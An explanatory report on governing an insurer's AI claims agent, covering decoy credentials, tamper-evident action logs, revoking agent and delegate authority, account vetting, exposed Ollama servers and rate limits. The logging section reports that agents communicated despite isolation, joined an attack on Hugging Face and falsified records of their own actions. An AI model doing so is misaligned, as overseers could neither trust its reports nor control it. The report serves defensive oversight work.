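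1. The security staff put a decoy in the settings of a test copy of the claims agent. Beside it they put a working key with a cap of £5.
2. A tester, at a time she hasn't announced, tries the decoy from outside the company's network. She then sends one small request a minute with the working key.
3. She records when the alarm sounds, when a person responds, and when the gateway first refuses the working key. The responder has to work out from the alarm which machine held the decoy and revoke everything stored there.

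Suppose that in a test the alarm sounds after two minutes, someone responds after 25, and the gateway refuses the working key after 50. At the Gemini thief's rate, a real theft lasting that long would have cost about $1,430. If the same test takes nine hours on a Sunday night, the cost rises to about $15,400, and the insurer should use the nine-hour time when it sets its caps.

Even 50 minutes is too slow to protect data from an attacker who needs five. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that, over five days in May 2026, attackers took planted AWS keys and tested most of them within 90 seconds. The study was small, but it and Microsoft's case suggest that the alarm should suspend the affected credentials automatically. Automatic suspension gives attackers another way to deny service, because anyone who finds the decoy can use it to stop the claims agent. The insurer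 can limit this risk by putting a different decoy on each machine and suspending only the credentials stored beside the decoy that was used.

A thief may steal the real key and leave the decoy alone, so a decoy that triggers no alert doesn't prove that no key was stolen. The thief can't do this if the gateway holds the real key and the agent can read only the decoy.

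## Recording actions and withdrawing authority

When a decoy alarm goes off, someone has probably broken into the claims agent's machine. The insurer then has to find out what the agent has already done, which requires a record made before the alarm, and stop it from doing more. Disabling the agent's identity isn't enough to stop it, because access tokens may still work, queued payments may still go through, and other agents may keep running.

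### What a record must contain

Suppose a claimant complains that £450 for her repair went to a stranger. To find out who did what on whose authority, the insurer needs an entry like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | handler-217 | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Agent | claims agent, instance 31 | Which program acted, and which copy of it? |
| Task | settle claim C-3307 | What was it supposed to be doing? |
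| Tool | refund tool | What did it call? |
| Arguments | £450, account from invoice D-118 | What did it ask for, and where did the values come from? |
| Decision | allowed under the £500 rule | Why did the request go through? |
| Policy version | refund policy 14 | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Outcome | paid, with the bank's reference | Did anything actually happen? |

The policy version is easy to leave out. If the payment went out on Monday and the insurer tightened its rules on Tuesday, an investigator without the version can't tell whether the refund tool violated a rule or the rule didn't exist yet. Zhou and Zhang also recommend recording the version of the grant behind each operation, so that after a revocation the insurer can identify the pending requests that depended on the withdrawn grant. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying every action to the credential the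 agent used and to the person who authorised it, and storing the agent's key in hardware.

A shared account, like the insurer's API key, leaves the agent field blank. A request's time and network address may not identify the program that sent it, because several may have been running behind the same gateway. If handlers also share an account, the person field doesn't identify which of them was involved.

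### Keeping the agent away from its own record

The gateway and the tools should record an agent's actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong or deliberately false. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another in July 2026 although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

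The insurer should keep the log in a separate account where the agent has no rights and the people who run the agent can't delete entries. It can also make tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses this with signed checkpoints, published regularly, that contain the number of entries and a hash of the history. Anyone who has kept a checkpoint can reject a later log that is shorter or has different earlier entries.

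A hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged. The insurer can look for unlogged actions by comparing the log with the payment system every day. If the bank made 385 payments and the log shows 383, two payments either bypassed the gateway or were lost from the log.

### What full logs cost in privacy

The fullest log would contain every document the agent read and every answer the model gave. It would help an investigator find the white text in an invoice, but it would also be a second copy of the claims files, including injuries, bank details and solicitors' letters. Anyone who can search the log could read thousands of customers' files, even if the records tool limits the agent to one. The log would also show how long each handler spent on each claim, which staff may reasonably see as surveillance.

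The insurer can divide the log in two. The main log holds the fields in the table, with references to documents instead of their contents, and the insurer keeps it for as long as it may have to explain a payment. A second store holds the contents for perhaps 30 days. Anyone opening it must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and each opening is logged. The hash chain should include a hash of the contents, not the contents themselves, so that the insurer can delete them without breaking the chain.

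An ordinary hash is not enough to protect sensitive values in the main log. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

If the insurer keeps the contents only briefly, a fraud may come to light after it has deleted them. The insurer could reasonably keep the contents longer for payments to a new account and delete them early for requests that only looked something up.

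### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how they operate. The company that provides such a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain. It also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance.

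Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

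The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not motor claims handling, so the claims agent probably falls outside them. The insurer would still have to comply with data protection law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate cybersecurity duty since August 2025.

### Withdrawing authority step by step

1. **Disable the identity.** The insurer disables the claims agent at the identity provider and removes its SPIRE registration, so that it can't renew its certificate.
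2. **Stop new access tokens.** Every authorization server that the agent uses has to refuse its requests, including exchanges and renewals. A client may hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens without another sign-in, and the insurer has to revoke that too.
3. **End live access tokens.** Tools may accept these until they expire, unless something tells the tools to stop.
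4. **Cancel queued work.** Payments, letters and scheduled jobs may be waiting in systems that never look at the agent's credentials again.
5. **Stop delegates.** Other agents may hold access tokens derived from the claims agent's.

The first two steps precede the others because an agent that can still obtain access tokens can start new delegates while staff are stopping the old ones.

*Optional Traps* (2026) gave each agent in an attacking group its own signed identity and planted a decoy credential. Three agents used the decoy within a minute of receiving it. The gateway revoked each agent's access at first use and refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy instead and lost its access. Decoys therefore cause more false alarms with agents than with ordinary programs, which don't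 look for credentials, and the insurer needs a quick way to reinstate an agent.

Work that an agent has already queued can continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the access token and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are correct, but another program can still carry out a message from the agent that a queue has already accepted.

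In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In at least one setup of each, a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A job that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, but one that didn't report completed its action.

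The safest place to stop queued work is the tool that would carry it out. Just before paying, the refund tool should check that the grant behind the job is still valid. Zhu and Wang's small test suite supports this. A scheduled action still went through after a cancellation or a central withdrawal of authority, but not when the service that performed the action also blocked it.

If the refund tool has already sent a payment to the bank, only the bank can stop it. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's grant prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. The insurer should treat the outcome as unknown until the bank confirms it, just as after a timeout.

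Whether withdrawing authority also stops delegates automatically depends on the product. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the token-exchange standard leaves this to each deployment. When Vault, a program for storing secrets and issuing credentials, revokes a credential, it normally revokes any credentials derived from it too. But it can also issue "orphan" credentials, which have no parent and so remain valid.

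### Three ways to end an access token

A tool can usually verify an access token by itself, using the authorization server's signature and the expiry time. This is fast, but it doesn't detect revocation. To address this, the insurer can shorten the token's lifetime, have the tool check each token with the authorization server, or have the server notify the tool when a token is revoked.

Suppose 40 copies of the claims agent each hold four access tokens, one for each of four tools, and each copy makes 30 calls a minute.

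| | Short lifetimes | Checking with the issuer | Pushed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to the remaining lifetime | Until the next call | As long as the message takes, or until expiry if it never arrives |
| Load on the issuer | 2.7 renewals a minute with 60-minute lifetimes, 32 with five-minute ones | 1,200 checks a minute | One message to each receiver per revocation |
| If the issuer is unreachable | Calls continue until the access tokens expire | The tool has to refuse every call or accept it unchecked | Calls continue, but no revocations arrive |

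Checking an access token with its issuer gives the shortest dependable delay before a revocation takes effect. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra network request as acceptable in most cases, though its scheme for revoking part of a delegation tree becomes slower as the tree gets deeper. A tool that caches each answer for 30 seconds reduces the load, but it may accept a token for up to 30 seconds after it is revoked.

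Pushed signals now have a common format. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system send signed security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events. The final versions of both were announced in September 2025 (Tulshibagwale, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users", so the events can apply to agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes events for a revoked session, a changed credential and a device that no longer meets security rules. Products don't have to support all three, so the insurer should ask each supplier whether its product supports the revoked-session event.

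A revocation message may be received and still have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent CAEP revocations from Keycloak, an open-source identity server, to two receivers that each served four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message. The researchers then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, and 112 of 225 calls still took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again when they rebuilt the whole system. Without the fault, no calls took effect. The share of calls that took effect depends on how the researchers divided them between the receivers, and doesn't measure how often such faults happen.

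An AI agent also attempted ten file and database tasks, each of them twice. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, and all of them failed. When the fault kept the revocation from reaching the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed something. Keycloak had marked the revocation message as delivered, so it did not send it again.

The insurer would probably do best to combine several measures. Five-minute token lifetimes limit the damage when everything else fails, and pushed signals usually make revocation take effect sooner. The refund tool can also check with the issuer before each payment, because 400 refunds a day add almost nothing to the load. Short lifetimes and issuer checks make the agents depend more on the authorization server, whose failure is a separate problem.

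### How 60 minutes becomes 120

Suppose the claims agent passes approved refunds to a payments agent. Access tokens last 60 minutes, and the authorization server will exchange any unexpired token without checking whether its original holder is still enabled.

The claims agent gets a one-hour access token at 9:00, and the insurer disables the agent a moment later. At 9:59 the payments agent exchanges that token for one of its own, which lasts until 10:59, so the authority remains usable for almost two hours after the insurer withdrew it. Each further handover can add up to another hour. With token lifetime *L* and *n* handovers, withdrawn authority can remain usable for at most (*n* + 1) × *L*.

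The authorization server can prevent this growth by never letting a delegate's access token outlast its parent's:

delegate's expiry = min(time of issue + *L*, parent's expiry)

The payments agent's access token would then expire at 10:00. The table shows the longest that access could last after one handover and, in brackets, the most the agents could pay out at one £500 refund a minute.

| Lifetime | Delegate gets a full lifetime | Parent's expiry limits the delegate |
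|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 120 minutes (£60,000) | 60 minutes (£30,000) |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes (£5,000) | 5 minutes (£2,500) |

Shortening the token lifetime helps more here, but the limit on expiry becomes more important as the chain gets longer. With five handovers and five-minute access tokens, authority could last half an hour without the limit and five minutes with it.

These figures assume that the authorization server receives notice of the revocation immediately. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest budgeting for the agent's rate of action multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. If notice takes two minutes to arrive, the £2,500 becomes £3,500. Many tools also accept an access token for a short time after it expires, to allow for differences between their clocks and the issuer's.

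The limit is inconvenient for long jobs because the payments agent must get a new access token every few minutes, and it can do so only if its parent has renewed first. But each renewal also gives the authorization server a chance to refuse.

### An agent that serves several principals

Suppose a complaints agent also uses the payments agent to send compensation. If the insurer revokes the claims agent and everything below it, compensation payments stop too. If the insurer doesn't revoke the payments agent, refunds may continue.

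VERA (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents) treats delegations as a graph. Each agent is a point and each delegation an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. An agent has authority if an unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the insurer's authorization server. When someone withdraws edge *e* from graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

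*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a path in *G* reaches, and the backslash means "except those in". If the insurer withdraws the edge from the claims agent to the payments agent, a path through the complaints agent still reaches the payments agent, so *T* is empty and it keeps working.

When several edges are withdrawn together, one calculation has to cover all of them. Suppose the insurer withdraws both edges to the payments agent. If each withdrawal is calculated separately, the other path is treated as intact, so the agent is not removed even though no path to it remains. In simulated graphs, handling each edge separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

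Liu, Yu and Jiang compared VERA with two simpler methods on 1,960 withdrawals of authority in workflows they ran in LangGraph. Revoking everything below the withdrawn edge was correct in 35.7% of cases. In all 320 cases where another agent still authorised the shared agent, this method cut it off and VERA didn't. Revoking only the agents within one organisation was correct in 49.0% of cases. It missed some in all 880 cases where some of the agents that should have lost authority belonged to another organisation. The researchers chose the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often these errors occur in practice.

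VERA determines who should lose authority but doesn't communicate that decision. It also assumes that one valid path is enough, so a payment that needs two approvals would require a different rule. If an attacker has taken over the payments agent, the insurer should revoke all the authority the agent holds, regardless of who granted it.

Keeping the payments agent also creates a risk, because its queue may still contain refunds from the claims agent. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent could carry out such jobs under its remaining authority. Each job therefore has to record which delegation it depends on. The payments agent should drop the claims agent's jobs unless someone with current authority approves them again.

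### A timed revocation drill

The insurer can test all five steps by revoking a working agent on test systems and counting what it still completes:

1. A tester starts a test copy of the claims agent that pays £1 on dummy claims every ten seconds. She also puts 12 payments in a queue, schedules a letter for later, and has the payments agent obtain a fresh access token.
2. At a time she hasn't announced, she asks the staff on duty to revoke the claims agent. She notes when the issuer records the decision, when each receiver acknowledges it and when each tool first refuses a call.
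3. She counts the payments and letters that completed after the issuer recorded the decision. She takes the count from the payment and letter systems, because the gateway's log would omit anything that bypassed the gateway.
4. She keeps counting until after the last access token has expired and the last scheduled job was due.

Suppose 21 payments complete after the revocation. Three come from the claims agent in the first 30 seconds, before the signal reaches the refund tool, and these are the only ones a faster signal would have prevented. The 12 queued payments all go through, so the refund tool isn't checking grants before it pays. The other six come from the payments agent, so nobody stopped the delegate.

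The insurer might allow payments for 30 seconds after a revocation and none from any source after that. The tester should also confirm that the complaints agent can still send compensation, because otherwise a drill that stopped every agent would pass.

A count of zero actions completed after an agent's authority is withdrawn shows little unless the log also records refused attempts, because the agent may have already finished its work. If a supplier's tool can't report which actions it completed, the tester should record that part of the result as unknown, not as a pass.

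## Deciding who may use a model service

Revoking access has little effect on someone who can easily get it back. If the insurer's model provider closes an abusive account, the owner may open another a minute later. Anyone who runs a model service therefore has to decide what a person must show or pay before getting an account.

### Five ways to admit a user

| Requirement | Cost of each extra account to an attacker | Burden on honest users | What the service learns | Whom it excludes |
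|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | A network address | Nobody |
| Email address | Very low, because a program can create addresses in bulk | A minute | An address, perhaps under a false name | Almost nobody |
| Payment card | A card number, which may be prepaid or stolen | A few minutes | Usually a name and a bank | People without a card the service accepts |
| Verified organisation | A registered company or a convincing imitation | Days of paperwork | The firm and a responsible person | Hobbyists and informal groups |
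| Vetted individual | A false or borrowed identity and a plausible reason for access | Days or weeks | An identity document, a job and an intended use | People without documents or an institution to vouch for them |

A payment card also lets the service charge for use, so an attacker who uses his own card pays for the load he creates. If he uses a stolen card, the bank will probably reverse the payment and the provider will bear the cost.

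Verifying an organisation covers many users with one check. The provider then has to limit the organisation's total consumption, or one approved company could create a thousand accounts and get a thousand allowances. Vetting individuals takes attackers the most effort to get past, but it leaves the provider holding identity documents that could be stolen. An outside company can do the vetting and report only the result, but the documents could then be stolen from that company.

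The provider can vary its requirements with the access a customer wants. It could accept an email address for a small usage allowance, require a payment card for a larger one, and reserve stricter checks for customers who want very high limits or dangerous features.

### The price of an account

A limit on each account restrains an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose the service has spare capacity *C*, each account may use up to *L*, and an account costs *p*. An attacker needs about *C*/*L* accounts to use up the spare capacity, so the attack costs about:

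cost = *p* × *C* / *L*

If a service has spare capacity for 10 million text tokens a minute and limits each account to 50,000 a minute, an attacker needs 200 accounts to use it all. Raising the cost of an account from $1 to $50 raises the cost of the attack from $200 to $10,000, even though the limit stays the same.

Access costs an attacker only as much as the cheapest route, which may be to buy or steal an account instead of opening one. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* cites Google research on an underground service that sells unlimited model use for about $60 a month and probably relies on stolen keys.

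The formula covers only the price of the accounts. If a paid service charged $2 per million text tokens, the same attack would also incur usage charges of $20 a minute, or $1,200 an hour. The price of an account therefore matters most where use is free, where new customers get trial credit, or where the attacker pays with someone else's card.

The cost of an attack also depends on how long each account survives. If the provider closes every attacking account after 30 minutes, the attacker needs 48 sets of 200 accounts to keep the service full for a day. At $1 per account, a day's attack costs $9,600 instead of $200.

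The provider can also lower the limit *L* for new accounts. At 5,000 text tokens a minute, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts. Honest new customers would have to wait for a higher limit, but most of them probably need less than established customers.

### A network of 20,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, so they could train their own models on the answers. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

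The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. According to Anthropic, the developers bought model access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. If each of those accounts could use 50,000 text tokens a minute, together they could use a billion, or 100 times the spare capacity in the example above.

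Anthropic competes with the three developers, and its post also argues for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't examine the account data behind its accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic found the DeepSeek accounts partly through shared features such as payment methods, timing and patterns of use. A provider that can link accounts can apply one limit to the whole group, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more linked accounts. But honest customers can share these features too. For example, a university may pay for hundreds of students with one card.

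The fraudsters most often exploited Anthropic's sign-up routes for education, security research and start-ups, and the company has since strengthened its checks there. Such programmes often exist to help people who would struggle to pay or to pass the usual checks, so stricter checks may exclude some of the people the programmes were meant to help.

### Servers that admit everyone by accident

Some organisations run a model on their own server and put it on the internet without authentication. Anyone can then use it without an account, and only the server's capacity limits how much each person can use it.

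Many of these servers run Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. It has no built-in authentication (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Ollama in the Wild*). An ordinary installation accepts requests only from its own machine, but the standard Docker instructions make it listen on every network connection, and tutorials often tell users to change the setting so that other computers can reach it. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then run the models, delete them or install new ones.

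In the most recent count, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). On 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, the list of installed models showed signs that strangers had accessed the server. Running an existing model leaves no trace in that list, so strangers may have used more than 4,209 of the servers.

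Other counts are much higher, mainly because they cover longer periods. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, 23,000 of which generated most of the activity. Rapid7 and Xu and colleagues may have used different scanning methods, so Rapid7's lower figure doesn't show that the problem has halved since February.

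SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools. At a minimum, the owner of an exposed server pays for the electricity used to answer strangers' requests. If the model is also connected to the owner's files, a stranger may be able to read them by asking the model.

Ollama's maintainers have declined several times to add authentication. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), they recommend a proxy, a separate program that checks each request before it reaches Ollama, because organisations authenticate users in different ways. That works for a firm like the insurer, which already has a gateway, but many owners seem to set up a server and never return to it. Xu and colleagues followed addresses running versions with known security flaws, and at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. A safe default would protect these owners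 better than a recommendation to add a proxy.

An operator can check for this mistake in a minute by requesting the server's model list from outside its own network and confirming that the request fails.

### Vetting people for dangerous capabilities

Rationing each account's use works against denial of service because an attacker needs many accounts to overload the service. It does much less against someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital. One account may be enough for that, so the provider has to make even a single account hard for such a person to get.

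Under tiered access, everyone can use a general model that refuses the riskiest requests, and the provider strictly vets only the users who want a version that refuses fewer of them. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's launch post says that the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

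Restricting a capability to vetted users lets people who defend computer systems use it without opening it to everyone, but the vetting also excludes some defenders. An independent researcher who finds flaws in her spare time, for example, may have no employer to confirm what she does. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider should bind its credential to the user's device and keep a close record of its use. Vetting can't stop an approved user from passing the model's answers to someone else.

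### Limits without names

A service can also limit people without knowing who they are. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards published in 2024, does this with passes that a user gets under her own name and spends anonymously. One version uses a blind signature, in which the service signs a number without seeing it:

1. The user logs in, and the service checks that she has passes left in today's allowance.
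2. Her device picks a random number *m* and a second random number *r*, which will hide the first. It sends the service *m* × *r*ᵉ, where *e* is part of the service's public key. All of this arithmetic is modulo *n*, the other part of the key.
3. The service signs by raising what it received to the power *d*, its private key. The result is *m*ᵈ × *r*, because *d* undoes *e*. The service deducts one pass from her allowance and returns the result.
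4. Her device divides by *r* and obtains *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a number that the service has never seen. (Real systems first hash and pad the number.)
5. Later, without logging in, her device sends *m* and *m*ᵈ with a request. The service checks the signature and refuses the pass if anyone has already used that number.

If the service issues each account 100 passes a day, no account can make more than 100 requests a day, and the service can't match a request to a name.

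A proposed successor, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), replaces the 100 passes with one credential. Each time the user presents it, her device computes a tag from a hidden secret and a counter, and proves that the counter is within the limit without revealing the counter's value. If she reuses a counter value, the tag repeats and the service refuses the request. ARC still counts requests, which suits a model service poorly because requests differ so much in size. Another proposal, Anonymous Credit Tokens, lets the user spend varying amounts from a hidden balance.

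None of these designs changes the price calculation, because an attacker with 200 accounts still gets 200 allowances. The service also has more trouble noticing that the accounts belong together, because anonymity removes the links between requests that helped Anthropic find its fraudulent accounts. If the service can't identify an abusive user, it can't cut her off individually, so it has to stop accepting everyone's passes or wait for hers to run out. The user isn't fully anonymous either if her network address or the text of her question identifies her. Anonymous credentials are therefore best for small allowances of ordinary use, where an abuser can do little harm.

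### When the provider ends access

Each check that helps a provider keep attackers out also lets it refuse a customer, such as the insurer. If the insurer's claims agent depends on that provider, the provider's control over access is a loss of governance for the insurer.

Cursor, a widely used AI coding tool, had offered OpenAI's models for almost four years when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It acknowledged that the decision would affect developers most.

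OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement to keep OpenAI's models, now including Astra, in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how customers may use the models and their outputs. The companies haven't explained what those protections are.

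OpenAI may have had good reason to distrust the new owner, but it also sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision made access to models a way to compete. Developers who relied on Cursor couldn't tell which motive mattered more and had no say in the outcome. They spent 76 days expecting a cutoff and another 20 not knowing whether one would come.

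As a fallback, they could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, at standard prices, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The insurer should likewise find out which of its suppliers' products depend on a model provider, and whether it could contract with that provider directly.

The 76 days were the longest notice Cursor's contract provided. The insurer should rehearse moving the claims agent to another model, time the rehearsal, and then negotiate a notice period longer than the move takes. That notice period may not apply when the provider suspects abuse, for example after a thief uses the insurer's key, because the provider will want to suspend access at once.

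The insurer needs a right of appeal in those cases because automated abuse checks make mistakes. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. If its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, the provider would close 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the closures would be errors. The contract should give the insurer a reason for any suspension, a named contact and a deadline for a decision. It could also require the provider to reduce the insurer's limit during the appeal instead of cutting it off, unless continued use would be dangerous.

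Appeals take time, so the insurer also needs a second provider, which must run its own models or at least not resell those of the first. The insurer should open an account there in advance, since verification can take days, and send it perhaps 5% of real requests to check that the claims agent works properly with the other model. Because the gateway holds the providers' keys, the insurer can switch without issuing new credentials to its agents. The drawbacks are that a second company sees customers' data and that the insurer has to test every change to the agent with both models.

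### Buying a hundred accounts

The provider can find out how hard its accounts are to obtain by having a tester try to get a hundred of them through each sign-up route. Testing with one account isn't enough, because the first may take an afternoon and the rest a few seconds each, once the tester has written a program to open them. Some checks also respond only when many similar accounts appear.

1. The tester opens accounts as cheaply as she can, using only email addresses, phone numbers and cards that she may lawfully use. She records the money and hours spent, including those spent on failed attempts.
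2. After a week, she runs all the surviving accounts at their full limit at the same time, on a test copy of the service that applies the same checks. An account counts as working only if it still gets its full allowance.
3. She divides the total cost by the number of working accounts. She also notes what underground sellers charge, without buying anything.

Suppose a hundred working accounts cost an attacker $600 through the ordinary route, which requires a card, and $90 through the student programme. With the same spare capacity and limit as before, exhausting the service would cost $1,200 by the first route and $180 by the second. The provider could ask students for more proof, or it could lower the limit on student accounts to 7,500 text tokens a minute, which would raise the cost of an attack through those accounts to $1,200 without turning any student away.

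The provider should also count the honest applicants who give up or fail at each check. Otherwise it could improve its result by making sign-up so difficult that hardly anyone gets an account.

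## Limiting how much each caller can consume

After a provider decides who gets an account, it must decide how much each account may use. The insurer must make the same decision at its gateway, where seven programs share one provider's limit and one bill.

### What to count

Requests are the easiest thing for a gateway to count, but they vary too much in size for a request cap to limit consumption evenly. Under a cap of 60 requests a minute, a caller whose requests contain 100,000 text tokens each can send 6 million tokens a minute, while a caller whose requests contain 500 tokens each can send only 30,000. To hold the first caller to 30,000 as well, the insurer would have to lower the cap to about one request every three minutes, which would make the service useless to the second caller.

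| What to count | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Floods of small requests | The size of each request |
| Input text tokens | Long documents | Long answers |
| Output text tokens | Long answers | Long documents |
| Simultaneous requests | The memory one caller can occupy at once | A rapid series of short requests |
| Computing time | The real load on the server | Paid tools that run elsewhere |
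| Money | The bill, across models and paid tools | Short bursts that slow the service but cost little |

A quota needs to weight input and output differently, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes its output one text token at a time. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output text token on Amazon's model-hosting service uses 5 units of quota on older Claude models, 10 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 on Opus 4.8. Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* instead lists separate limits for input and output. For Claude Opus 4.6, Databricks allows 200,000 text tokens of input and 20,000 of output a minute.

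Even weighted text tokens only approximate the load. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 32 requests at once and increased the length of each from 3,840 to 122,880 text tokens. Each step of generating output then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long on two models, but only 1.1 times as long on a third, which stores its text in compressed form.

The insurer can't measure computing time on the provider's servers, so it should limit each caller's tokens per minute, simultaneous requests and daily spending. The spending limit catches slow, steady overuse, like the three weeks of overuse that METR missed.

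### The allowance bucket

Most services enforce a rate limit with an algorithm that engineers call a token bucket, although its tokens are neither access tokens nor text tokens. "Allowance bucket" is a clearer name. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most *B* units of allowance and refills at a steady rate *r*. Every request takes out its cost, and the gateway refuses or delays a request that costs more than the bucket holds. Over any period *t*, a caller can therefore consume at most:

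*B* + *r* × *t*

Suppose the claims agent's bucket holds 100,000 text tokens and refills at 20,000 a minute.

| Period | Most the agent can consume | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 minutes | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,300,000 | 21,667 |

The bucket's capacity limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate limits long-run use. If the agent empties its bucket and then needs 60,000 text tokens, it has to wait three minutes. It can never send a request of 150,000 because that exceeds the bucket's capacity, so the capacity must be at least as large as the largest legitimate request.

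Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously. Resetting a counter every minute is simpler, but it lets a caller use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it. Anthropic also warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a program that sends ten at once may get errors even though it is far below the per-minute limit.

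The gateway only has to store each bucket's level and the time of the last update, because it can calculate the refill when the next request arrives. If the insurer runs three copies of the gateway, the copies have to share these records so that each caller doesn't get a separate bucket on each one.

### Charging for an answer of unknown length

The gateway has to admit or refuse a request before anyone knows how long the answer will be. It can require the caller to state a maximum length, deduct the input plus that maximum from the caller's allowance, and return the unused part when the model finishes. In Databricks' example, the gateway reserves 500 output tokens for a request, which uses 350, and returns the other 150.

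Leaving the maximum output length unset, or setting it too high, can block a legitimate caller. AWS's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock* describes a request to Claude Sonnet with 1,000 text tokens of input and no stated maximum. AWS reserves the model's full 64,000 tokens for the output, so the request counts as 65,000 tokens while the model writes a 100-token answer. Under a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, three such requests would block a fourth. But a maximum that is too low cuts letters off in mid-sentence, so the insurer should set it just above the length of the longest letter the agent normally writes.

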